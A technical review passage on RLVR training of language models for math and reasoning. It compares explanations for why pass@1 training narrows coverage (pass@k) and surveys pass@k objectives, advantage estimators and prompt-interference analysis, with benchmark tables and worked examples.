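Nguyen and colleagues tested their explanation with a training method called SELF, which trains only on problems the model gets wrong when it always picks the likeliest token. SELF also replaces the usual penalty with one that penalizes forgetting the base model's solutions more heavily. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were as follows, with k = 1,024 on the two AIME sets and 256 on Minerva.

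| Benchmark | Measure | Base model | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | pass@1 | 16.9% | 28.0% | 25.8% |
| AIME24 | pass@k | 81.8% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| AIME25 | pass@1 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 14.6% |
| AIME25 | pass@k | 67.6% | 58.6% | 72.0% |
| Minerva | pass@1 | 11.6% | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| Minerva | pass@k | 66.9% | 60.7% | 71.7% |

The AIME figures for pass@k deserve little weight, since random guessing would cover about 64% of problems in 1,024 attempts. On Minerva, which is better evidence, SELF kept the whole gain in pass@1 and raised coverage above the base model's. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SELF recovered only part of the coverage that GRPO lost on Minerva and stayed about two points below the base model. Because SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, these results can't show which change mattered.

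### Updates on problems the model already solves

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* attributes the narrowing to the choice of training problems. A small increase in a problem's success probability p raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase, and for large k this factor is close to zero unless p is very small. If one of eight rollouts is correct and p really is 1/8, pass@256 is already within about 10^(−15) of 1. Further updates on the problem, which the paper calls overtraining, can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and they keep concentrating the model's probability on the solution paths it already samples most often.

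One success in eight rollouts doesn't guarantee that p is near 1/8. The paper allows for this by treating every value of p as equally likely before the rollouts. The expected value of an update for pass@256 is then 8.73 after no successes, 0.27 after one success, and less than 0.01 after two or more. But this assumption tends to overestimate p on hard benchmarks, where many problems have p close to zero. A problem with p = 0.005 has about a 4% chance of producing a success in eight rollouts, yet its pass@256 is only about 72%, so some updates that the paper counts as overtraining could still add coverage.

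The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 7,500 training problems, with eight rollouts per problem and 20 passes through the data. The share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the training effort went to problems the model had nearly mastered. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems kept rising, but pass@1 on MATH-500 levelled off at around 72%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

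In a further experiment, each version of the model learned only from problems with a particular number of correct rollouts out of eight, either zero, one, four or eight. Learning only from problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both of the difficult benchmarks tested. Learning from problems with more correct rollouts tended to lower pass@256, and by more as the number of correct rollouts rose.

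GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers, but this experiment gave every wrong rollout a score of −1, so the model could learn from such a group. Penalizing every possible attempt equally, right or wrong, would make the average update zero, because the model's probabilities must add up to one. A group of failures leaves out the correct attempts, so penalizing it pushes the model weakly towards them on average. If the model's chance of answering correctly is p = 0.01, a penalized wrong attempt gives about 1% of the push that a rewarded correct one would give.

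The restricted runs are the best evidence for overtraining, but they vary both which problems the model practises and whether updates reward or penalise its attempts. Every update is a penalty on problems with no successes and a reward on problems with eight. Coverage could therefore have fallen because the model practised solved problems or because training rewarded its most common solution paths so heavily. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives some independent support to the first explanation. It found that training on hard problems raised pass@k and training on easy ones lowered it. In ordinary training, pass@128 fell mainly because the model lost the ability to solve problems it could solve before. But after long training on hard problems alone, the model began to forget easy ones, and pass@1 fell.

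Bayesian Boundary Gating is a remedy based on the overtraining account. It weights each problem by how much an update is likely to add to pass@k and skips problems where that gain is negligible. It also gives correct rollouts less weight than wrong ones. On OlympiadBench, the method raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO, and left pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%. On AIME 2025, GRPO raised pass@1 from 7.4% to 10.8% but lowered pass@256 from 53.3% to 46.7%, while the gated method raised them to 9.9% and 63.3%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gated method's ten-point gain in pass@256 amounts to three problems.

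Stopping training early recovers much of the same loss. The paper also reports on a model trained with a method that gives correct rollouts less weight but doesn't skip any problems. Stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised that model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4% but lowered its pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%. All these results come from one training set and models of about the same size.

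Repeating training problems can also help a model find solutions it rarely samples. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, training on the same problems again gave a rare behaviour more chances to succeed and be reinforced. But repetition can also further entrench the solutions a model already prefers.

### The Matthew effect

A model's average score can rise a lot without any improvement on the hardest problems. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) split the 30 AIME 2025 problems into three groups by how well the open model Olmo 3 7B did on them before RL. The hard group contained every problem the model failed in all 32 attempts. Noukhovitch divided the rest evenly into a medium group, with an average pass@1 of 3.8%, and an easy group, with 22.7%.

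Most of the improvement came from the easy group, which went from partly solved to mostly solved. The hard group barely improved, and at the end of training most of its problems still had no success in 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more, and proposes a training method called Never Give Up to counter it.

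The model failed even these "easy" problems more than three times out of four. *What Outcome RL Buys* measured how much the success rate on a training problem had changed by the next time the model saw it. The rate rose by 16 to 18 percentage points on problems with one to six correct rollouts out of eight, but by only two to five points on the rest. The model learns most from a group of rollouts that contains both right and wrong answers to compare, so it also gains little on problems it almost always solves. Noukhovitch's easy group began within the one-to-six range, so the two results agree.

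The Matthew effect explains why pass@k can stall while pass@1 rises. A problem that the model solves with probability p = 0.227 per attempt already has a pass@32 above 99.9%, so solving it reliably adds a lot to pass@1 and practically nothing to pass@32. But hard problems that stay unsolved don't lower pass@k. It falls only if the model gets worse at some problems, and the Matthew effect doesn't explain why that happens.

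### Does pass@1 itself reward concentration?

An earlier explanation was that training narrows a model's answers because it raises reward by reducing entropy. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui and colleagues found that the curve R = −a·e^H + b described the relation between a model's test performance R and its token-level entropy H during training, where the constants a and b depend on the model and data. As entropy falls, performance rises towards a ceiling of b − a, which it reaches at zero entropy. Each equal drop in entropy adds less performance than the one before. The curve fitted ordinary runs well, but this doesn't show that entropy has to fall for performance to improve. Wu and colleagues found that token-level entropy rose in ProRL and DAPO-32B while the final answers became less varied, so token-level entropy is also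 an unreliable guide to coverage.

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, traces the concentration to pass@1 as an objective. Let q(a) be the probability that the model gives the final answer a, and let a* be the correct answer. Pass@1 on the problem is then simply q(a*). A Brier score is a standard way to grade forecasts made as probabilities. In the version needed here, a higher score is better:

Brier score = 2q(a*) − Σ q(a)²

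Adding Σ q(a)² to both sides and halving gives

pass@1 = ½ × Brier score + ½ × Σ q(a)².

The sum of squares is the probability that two attempts give the same answer, right or wrong, so it grows whenever probability concentrates on fewer answers. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.2, which makes pass@1 0.2 however the rest is distributed. If one wrong answer has the other 0.8, the sum is 0.68 and the Brier score is −0.28. If eight wrong answers have 0.1 each, the sum is 0.12 and the Brier score is 0.28.

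In this example, pass@1 doesn't favour a single wrong answer over eight, because the identity's reward for agreement and the lower Brier score cancel exactly. It lacks the Brier score's penalty for confident mistakes. Pass@1 does favour concentration when a model can't tell which of several answers is right. Suppose answer A is correct for 60% of a large set of similar-looking problems and answer B for the rest, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart.

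| How the model answers | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in 60% of attempts, B in 40% | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Suppose the correct answer is A for 60% of problems and B for the other 40%. Training on pass@1 pushes the model to answer A every time, so it never solves the problems whose answer is B. The Brier score is highest when the model's answers match the 60–40 split. Fan's proposed method, Proper Scoring Policy Optimization, builds on treating a model's sampled answers as a forecast.

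Fan also divides the errors that a model makes in single attempts into four layers:

- errors that disappear at a lower sampling temperature
- errors that disappear when the model takes a majority vote over many attempts
- errors on problems where the correct answer turns up but isn't the most frequent one
- errors on problems where the correct answer never turns up

Almost all of GRPO's reduction in errors was in the first two layers, so lower temperature or voting could also have produced much of its gain in pass@1. Errors in the third layer increased because training strengthened the most frequent answer even when it was wrong. This made correct minority answers rarer, moving them towards the low probabilities at which pass@k starts to fall. Fan found no change in the fourth layer, which contains the problems the model never solved.

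GRPO lowers a wrong answer's probability when the same group of rollouts also contains a correct one. The model is therefore most likely to grow more confident in wrong answers on problems where it gets no such correction, either because it never trained on them or because every rollout failed.

### Which explanations compete

Most of these accounts are compatible. Sampling feedback explains why common paths become more likely relative to rare ones, the Matthew effect describes which problems benefit, and overtraining explains why those benefits soon stop adding to pass@k. None of them explains a loss of coverage unless training on some problems also changes the answers to others, as Nguyen and colleagues argue. *What Outcome RL Buys* suggests why the harm might spread more easily than the benefit. Learning to finish an answer within the length limit helped across problems, because every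 problem requires it, but the study found no evidence that solutions to particular hard problems transferred to others. If that holds generally, habits shared across problems, such as reasoning in words, spread widely, while a new solution mostly helps only with the problem on which it was learned.

The clearest disagreement is over whether pass@1 is the wrong objective or RLVR merely optimises it badly. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* describes an ideal solution that keeps every correct path, which suggests that the optimisation is at fault. Fan's argument suggests that even perfect optimisation would discard correct minority answers. The two conclusions differ because the ideal solution adjusts the model's answers to each problem separately, as if the model could always identify which ones the checker would accept. That assumption is reasonable for training problems the model has seen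 many times. On new problems the model often can't identify the correct ones, and pass@1 then favours always giving the most likely answer.

Sampling feedback can't be the only cause of reduced coverage, since supervised fine-tuning can also reduce coverage and doesn't involve sampling from the model.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) challenges an assumption behind most of these accounts, that RLVR systematically makes easy problems easier and hard ones harder. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), for example, explains the crossover by this polarisation. But problems that start with the same p can also end training with different values of p. This scatter alone is enough to lower pass@k, even if training doesn't favour easy problems, because for a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when all problems have the same p.

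The same paper compared nine public RLVR models with their base models on the same problems, and no crossover remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Other researchers had cited four of the nine as primary evidence for sharpening. Small benchmarks make real crossovers hard to confirm, so training may still have reduced coverage. Comparisons of finished models are therefore weak grounds for choosing between explanations. Experiments that change which problems a model learns from, such as the restricted runs in the overtraining paper, are more informative.

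## What happens when pass@k itself is the training objective?

In most experiments, training on pass@k raises pass@k above the level that ordinary training reaches. Pass@1 often ends up a few percentage points lower, but it can end up much higher on tasks where ordinary training makes little progress. The drop in pass@1 usually disappeared in runs that switched back to training on pass@1 for the last part.

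### How the objective reweights problems

On a problem with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Write ∇p for the gradient of p, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises p fastest. By the chain rule,

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p.

On any single problem, pass@k training therefore updates the model in the same direction as pass@1 training, but scales the update by a multiplier. In the overtraining account, the same multiplier measures how much an update adds to pass@k.

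The gradient of p also depends on p. If a single logit controls whether the model succeeds, a small change in that logit changes p in proportion to p(1 − p). Multiplying this by the weight gives the objective's gradient with respect to the logit, shown here for k = 8.

| Success probability p | Weight, 8(1 − p)^7 | Push under pass@1 | Push under pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 0.010 | 0.074 |
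| 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.090 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 | 0.090 | practically 0 |

Compared with pass@1 training, pass@8 training gives more weight to problems whose single-attempt success rate p is below about 0.26 and less to the rest. A problem that the model solves half the time gets a sixteenth of the training signal it would get under pass@1, because its pass@8 is already 99.6%. The signal is strongest near p = 0.11, compared with p = 0.5 under pass@1, and it is still weak on problems the model almost never solves. A larger k moves the emphasis further towards hard problems. With k = 64, even a problem with p = 0.1 gets only 0.08 times its pass@1 weight.

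### Estimating the objective from a group of rollouts

Training algorithms have to estimate this gradient from rollouts. They give each rollout a score called an advantage, which makes the rollout more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. In GRPO, the advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For pass@k, a rollout's advantage also has to depend on whether the other attempts succeeded.

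In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) draw k rollouts and score each one by the best reward in the group minus the best reward among the others. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a rollout scores 1 if it is the only correct one and 0 otherwise. When two rollouts are correct, both score 0, because the group would still have passed if either one were removed.

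A group has exactly one success with probability kp(1 − p)^(k−1), which is highest at p = 1/k. With k = 8 and p = 0.5, only about 3% of groups have exactly one success and so produce an update, which makes the estimate noisy. Tang and colleagues also test a version that subtracts the group's average advantage, which gives wrong rollouts a negative score when there is exactly one success. This reduces the noise, but the update follows the gradient of pass@(k−1) instead of pass@k.

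*Pass@K Policy Optimization* introduces PKPO, which lets k be smaller than the number of rollouts, n. It averages over every subset of k rollouts. In the simplest version, a correct rollout scores k/n. A wrong rollout scores k/n times the estimated chance that k − 1 of the other rollouts include a success. The experiments use a less noisy version, which applies Tang and colleagues' scoring rule within each subset and then averages.

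*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* starts by dividing the rollouts into groups of k and giving every member the best reward in its group. A second version needs fewer rollouts because it draws random groups that can overlap. The final version replaces the random draws with an exact formula for the average over all possible groups.

Suppose the model makes four attempts, A, B, C and D, of which only A is correct, and k is 2. Three of the six possible pairs contain A and succeed, so the average result is 1/2. Under Pass@k Training, A is 1/2 above that average because all its pairs succeed. Only one of B's three pairs succeeds, so B is 1/6 below the average, as are C and D. Dividing by the standard deviation of the pairs' results, also 1/2, gives A an advantage of 1 and each wrong attempt an advantage of −1/3. Under PKPO, three of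 the six pairs succeed only because of A, so A scores 1/2 and the others score 0.

### A correction to the advantage estimates

PKPO's update is correct on average, but its advantages are never negative. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) attribute unnecessary noise in the update to this. Max@K is the expected best reward among K attempts, which equals pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1. Adding the same constant to every advantage doesn't change the average update, but it makes the update from any one group noisier.

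The obvious remedy is to subtract the average score of the other rollouts. That would bias the gradient, because the others' scores depend on whether this rollout succeeded. Takashiro and colleagues instead recompute each of those scores with this rollout left out of the comparison. The resulting advantage has a simple form:

the success rate of k-rollout subsets that include this rollout − the success rate of those that exclude it.

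In the example, every pair with A succeeds and no pair without A does, so A's advantage is 1. Pairs with B succeed 1/3 of the time and pairs without B succeed 2/3 of the time, so B's advantage is −1/3. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. The method, MaxPO, requires at least k + 1 rollouts.

The table gives the advantage of a correct rollout followed by that of a wrong one, for four rollouts and k = 2.

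| Method | One correct | Two correct | Three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73, −0.58 | 1, −1 | 0.58, −1.73 |
| PKPO | 0.50, 0 | 0.33, 0 | 0.17, 0 |
| Pass@k Training | 1, −0.33 | 0.45, −0.45 | 0, 0 |
| MaxPO | 1, −0.33 | 0.33, −0.33 | 0, 0 |

With three correct rollouts, every pair already contains a correct one, so MaxPO and Pass@k Training make no update, while PKPO still pushes up all three. MaxPO and Pass@k Training otherwise differ only in the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each problem counts. *Pass@k Training* reports that its total push is greatest on problems with 25% accuracy, compared with 50% for GRPO. With 32 rollouts, its formula puts the peak at 25% for k = 4 and at about 13% for k = 8.

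Takashiro and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with K = 2. At the end of training, an approximate measure of gradient noise on the Llama model was 77.4% lower than under PKPO. Average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks was 2.4% higher for Llama and 5.2% higher for Qwen. GRPO remained competitive when k was very small, so the correction mainly improved coverage rather than single-attempt accuracy.

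### What happened to pass@1

Tang and colleagues found the clearest trade-off in programming. They trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on about 13,000 competition problems, once for pass@1 and once for pass@8. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* made similar comparisons with smaller models, three random seeds and 16 rollouts per problem. The ARC-AGI-1 tasks in the table are visual puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from examples.

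| Model and test | Pass@1 after pass@1 training | Pass@1 after pass@8 training | Larger k | Pass@k after pass@1 training | Pass@k after pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, CodeContests | 26.2% | 20.6% | 100 | 39.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TACO easy | 29.9% | 29.6% | 100 | 38.2% | 48.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 16 | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2% | 48.6% | 16 | 56.8% | 61.9% |
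| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 37.7% | 35.8% | 16 | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 67.4% | 63.6% | 16 | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 16 | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 16 | 8.0% | 43.1% |

The loss in pass@1 ranges from almost nothing on TACO, another set of programming problems, to 5.6 points on CodeContests. The loss also depends on the algorithm. Tang and colleagues repeated the programming experiment with PPO, which limits the size of each update and trains a second model to predict rewards. The version that subtracts the average advantage raised pass@1 on the CodeContests validation set from 20.0% to 21.6%, and pass@100 from 33.5% to 55.8%, but pass@1 on the test set fell from 24.9% to 22.6%.

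In mathematics, Tang and colleagues saw a mild trade-off during training with 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, but no clear trade-off with the 70-billion-parameter model on MATH. The largest model already solved about 90% of the training problems within four attempts, so groups with exactly one correct rollout were rare and pass@k training provided little training signal.

The ARC-AGI-1 results look quite different because ordinary training found few correct solutions to reinforce. The Gemma model solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once during training with the pass@1 objective, and 84% with the pass@8 objective. With more correct solutions to reinforce, pass@8 training raised both single-attempt accuracy and multi-attempt coverage.

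*Pass@k Training* found something similar when it trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve mazes of several sizes. After pass@1 training, the average pass@1 was 13.9% and pass@k was 14.4%, so additional attempts helped very little. After training with the exact pass@k formula, they were 47.7% and 65.0%.

Tang and colleagues note that pass@k updates are sparser, so the model moves less from its starting point in the same number of steps. This may explain some of the higher coverage but can't explain all of it, because pass@8 on the programming tests rose from the start of pass@k training, and stopping pass@1 training earlier would at best have prevented a decline.

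*Pass@k Training* also tested which part of the reweighting helps. Randomly rewarding 10% to 50% of wrong rollouts made both measures worse, so the benefit doesn't come from tolerating errors in general. Dropping all updates on easy problems delayed the stall in learning but didn't prevent it. Reducing the updates gradually as accuracy rose worked better.

A combined method used mostly ordinary GRPO-style advantages on hard problems and mostly pass@k advantages on easy ones. It beat pure pass@k training on both pass@1 and pass@k on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from limiting training on easy problems, as the overtraining account predicts. Emphasizing hard problems even more raised pass@k faster early in training but slowed the improvement in pass@1.

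### Lowering k during training

The value of k can change during a training run. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* trained a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The model finished with the same pass@1 as one trained on pass@1 throughout, and with higher pass@k for every larger k tested.

*Pass@k Training* tested the same order with several models. Each cell below gives pass@1 followed by pass@k, which the paper computed from eight attempts per problem. The puzzles are from Enigmata, and the mathematics figures are averages over four sets of competition problems.

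| Model and tasks | Pass@1 training only | Pass@k training only | Pass@k, then pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 12.9%, 21.3% | 17.9%, 29.8% | 30.8%, 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | 45.2%, 56.0% | 44.5%, 57.4% | 46.8%, 57.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 5.1%, 10.9% | 5.0%, 15.4% | 5.5%, 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 2.0%, 12.5% | 3.0%, 17.0% | 3.3%, 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | 21.2%, 48.7% | 20.9%, 52.9% | 24.2%, 52.2% |
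| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 28.8%, 57.6% | 29.0%, 60.9% | 31.4%, 58.6% |

In all six cases, the two-phase model had the highest pass@1 and still beat the pass@1-only model on pass@k. In mathematics, though, the second phase reversed some of the first phase's gain in coverage, and most of it for Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating both phases raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model further, to 25.7% and 54.7%.

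Much of the largest gain, for Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles, came from cryptographic puzzles. The model scored 1.2% on these after pass@1 training alone. With two-phase training, it scored 14.0% after the pass@k phase and 96.9% after the second phase. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 95.8% with pass@1 training alone, so the pass@k phase seems to have helped the smaller model learn to solve puzzles that the larger one could learn to solve without it.

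Some of the benefit of two phases could come from the additional training rather than the order of the objectives. On the mazes, however, pass@1 training had stopped producing gains, so more of it would probably not have helped. The other limitation is the small k, because eight attempts are too few to reveal a loss among problems that the model solves once in a hundred tries.

### Is pass@k a diagnostic or an objective?

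Yu's case against pass@k as a training objective is theoretical and starts from the fact that pass@k only rescales each problem's pass@1 gradient.

When p is close to zero, the weight is close to k, but usually every rollout fails, leaving no update for the weight to multiply. When p is close to one, the weight approaches zero, so training does almost nothing to make the model more reliable.

Yu also shows that pass@k and pass@1 converge as the model concentrates on one solution. If a single attempt fails with probability δ, the gap between them is δ − δ^k, which shrinks to zero as δ does. A second correct solution that is too rare to appear in the rollouts gets no reinforcement, just as under pass@1 training.

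Pass@k training gets no signal when every rollout fails, but neither does pass@1 training. This is a reason to look for ways to find the first success, not a reason to prefer pass@1. The ARC-AGI-1 results also show that amplifying rare successes can make a large difference. In practice, learning from one puzzle can make the first success on another more likely. Yu's analysis leaves this out because it treats a problem's success probability as if only updates on that problem could change it.

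Yu is right that pass@k gives no direct reward for using several correct methods. In the earlier algebra and geometry example, exact pass@k updates would lead the model along the same path as pass@1 updates, towards using algebra almost every time, but at a different speed. By the time the model succeeds in 70% of attempts, pass@8 training moves it about 570 times more slowly than pass@1 training. In a run of ordinary length, the model would practically stop there, still using geometry 12% of the time. Pass@k training therefore preserves alternatives on a problem mainly because its updates shrink as the success rate rises, while diversity bonuses reward alternatives directly.

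On a single problem, the pass@k update points in the same direction as the pass@1 update. But the full update is a sum over problems, and pass@k weights those problems differently, which can change the direction of the sum. As a result, pass@k training can solve problems that pass@1 training neglects, but it can also lower pass@1.

The best argument against using pass@k throughout training is that its training signal vanishes on easy problems. Training only on pass@8 barely rewards raising p from 0.5 to 0.9, which would explain why a later pass@1 phase helps. The experiments support using pass@k for part of training, especially on hard tasks, more than they support permanently replacing pass@1 with it.

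### Training successes back into the first answer

Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning can also transfer success from repeated attempts to the first answer. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) present GapFT, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, using only problems that it fails in one answer but solves within eight samples. The model generates the single answer by choosing the most likely token at each step, so their pass@1 differs slightly from the average over random samples.

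The experiments compared GapFT with two other ways of choosing the same number of training problems. One chose at random from all problems the model had solved, whether in one attempt or through repeated sampling. The other used only problems the model already solved in one attempt. Each method was trained with three seeds and tested on LogiQA 2.0 and ReClor, two sets of multiple-choice logic questions.

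| Model and test | Before training | Already solved only | Random correct | GapFT | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA | 50.3% | 55.8% | 60.3% | 62.6% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReClor | 55.4% | 61.3% | 69.1% | 70.7% | 73.8% |
| Mistral-7B, LogiQA | 47.3% | 49.7% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, ReClor | 48.8% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 54.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LogiQA | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.2% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
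| Qwen2.5-7B, ReClor | 72.2% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 72.5% | 73.2% |

GapFT beat random selection in every comparison, by 1.6 points on average, but only the Mistral result on LogiQA was statistically significant on its own. Training on all correct answers did better still, but it used three to almost fifty times as many problems. For Llama and Mistral, one answer after GapFT was about as accurate as two to four attempts by the original model with a perfect checker choosing among them. These figures measure only the first answer, so the fine-tuned models could have lost coverage.

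Recovered successes are easy to get on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options would find the right one within eight attempts 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues also kept the shortest correct response, and the Llama models' training targets were just the option letter. The method may therefore have taught the models which option to choose more than how to reason. On MATH, where guessing rarely works, GapFT raised Qwen2.5-7B from 62.8% to 66.1% and random selection raised it to 64.1%, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically clear.

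The successes that were easiest to find helped most. In a further experiment with Llama, about a quarter of the training set was problems solved by the first random sample, and the rest was problems the model had already solved. On LogiQA, this mix produced 81% of GapFT's advantage over training only on already solved problems, and on ReClor it produced 61%. Adding problems first solved in samples five to eight brought no clear net gain. The model solved more of its former failures, but it also got more of its former successes wrong because the new problems displaced already solved ones from the training set.

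Training on problems that the model could not solve by sampling hurt accuracy. Liu and colleagues used stored correct answers to select problems the model had failed, including many it had failed in all eight samples. This gave accuracy 9.5 points lower than GapFT on LogiQA and 6.9 points lower on ReClor. Most of the loss came from the model forgetting how to solve problems it had solved before. Adding many solved problems to both training sets closed the gap in a ReClor test.

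The possible gain also depends on how many failures repeated sampling can recover. Sampling recovered about a quarter of the test problems for Llama, under a tenth for Mistral and about 2% for Qwen. Qwen's first answer solved nearly everything that eight attempts could, so there was almost nothing to transfer.

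## Why can training on pass@k lower pass@1?

Training on pass@k can lower pass@1 because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Pass@k training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, and an update that helps with those can make the model worse at problems it usually solves. This effect is called prompt interference, and Barakat and colleagues worked out when it is strong enough to lower pass@1.

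Yu stressed that the pass@k and pass@1 gradients point the same way on any single problem. They can therefore conflict only when averaged over problems, which pass@k weights differently from pass@1.

### Interference and agreement

Let g(x) be the gradient of the success probability on problem x. The interference between problems x and y is the inner product g(x)·g(y). A small step of size η along g(x) changes the success probability on y by about η g(x)·g(y). If the inner product is negative, training on x makes the model worse at y.

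The pass@1 gradient, G, is the average of g(x) over all problems. The agreement score of a problem is

a(x) = g(x)·G.

A problem with a negative score conflicts with the average, so training on it alone would improve accuracy on that problem but lower pass@1 overall. The scores average to |G|², the squared length of G, so they can't all be negative.

Now write w(x) for the pass@k weight k(1 − p)^(k−1). The inner product of the two objectives' gradients is the average of w(x)a(x), which Barakat and colleagues split into two terms:

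∇pass@k · ∇pass@1 = (average of w) × |G|² + covariance of w and a.

The first term is never negative. The covariance is negative when the hard problems, which have large weights, tend to have low agreement scores. If a negative covariance is larger in magnitude than the first term, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient lowers pass@1.

### A worked example

Suppose 80% of problems are easy, with p = 0.7 and gradient (1, 0), and 20% are hard, with p = 0.05 and gradient (−0.5, 0.5). The average gradient G is (0.7, 0.1). The agreement score is 0.7 for an easy problem and −0.3 for a hard one, so training on the hard problems lowers pass@1.

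Under pass@1 training this does little damage, because the easy problems dominate the average. As k grows, their weight disappears:

| k | Weight of an easy problem | Weight of a hard problem | Inner product with the pass@1 gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 2.7 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 3.4 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 5.6 | −0.33 |

At k = 8, the first term of the identity is 0.56 and the covariance is −0.89, which add up to the −0.33 in the table. A step of size 0.01 along the pass@8 gradient raises the success rate on hard problems from 5.0% to 5.6% and lowers it on easy ones from 70.0% to 69.4%. Overall, pass@8 rises from 86.7% to 87.3%, while pass@1 falls from 57.0% to 56.7%. Pass@8 on the easy problems barely drops, because eight attempts at a 69% success rate almost never all fail.

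The inner product doesn't depend on the order of the gradients, so when it is negative, a small step along either gradient lowers the other metric. In this example, a step of the same size along the pass@1 gradient raises pass@1 to 57.5% and lowers pass@8 to 86.4%. A negative inner product can therefore explain both why pass@k training lowers pass@1 and why ordinary training lowers pass@k. It is also consistent with the two-phase runs in mathematics, where a final phase of pass@1 training raised pass@1 but lost some of the coverage gained earlier.

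Nguyen and colleagues measured interference in ordinary training. They sampled four responses to each training problem from the base model, then tracked how later updates changed the probability of the correct ones. The updates lowered that probability, and by more as training went on. This is only indirect evidence of harm, since one correct solution can become less likely because another has become more likely.

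### Why would two problems interfere?

Problems interfere most easily when the model can't tell them apart but they need different answers. Barakat and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model that chooses between two answers. It sees two problems through almost identical descriptions, but the correct answers are opposite. The model favours one answer, so it solves the easy problem 86% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. Their gradients point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98. (The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.)

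At k = 10, the hard problem gets a weight of 3.88 and the easy one about 0.0000002. One large step along the pass@10 gradient raises pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46, because the model now spreads its probability over both answers. Fan describes the same trade-off in arguing that pass@1 favours always giving the most likely answer.

Problems that have less in common can also interfere with each other. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on one problem at a time, with hundreds of updates on each. When training returned to the first problem, the model got better at it again but succeeded less often on others it had learned. Normal training mixes many problems in each update, so the effect there is probably weaker.

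### When the two objectives conflict

If no two problems interfere negatively, the identity implies that pass@1 and pass@k don't conflict for any k. They also don't conflict when some problems interfere negatively, as long as no problem has a negative agreement score, because the average of w(x)a(x) then can't be negative. Negative scores on easy problems do little harm, because pass@k training gives those problems almost no weight.

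For the two gradients to conflict, success rates must also differ between problems. If every p is about the same, so is every weight, and the pass@k gradient is just a rescaled pass@1 gradient. This may be why pass@8 training did so well on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The models could solve very few of them reliably at first, so nearly every puzzle had a weight close to 8, and there were few easy puzzles on which training could lower the success rate.

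Barakat and colleagues also derive a value of k above which a conflict is certain. Suppose a share q of the problems, or more, have agreement scores of −m or lower, and no problem has a score above B. Suppose also that p is at most ε on the conflicting problems and at least δ on all the others, with ε below δ. The threshold is

k* = 1 + log[(1 − q)B / (qm)] / log[(1 − ε) / (1 − δ)].

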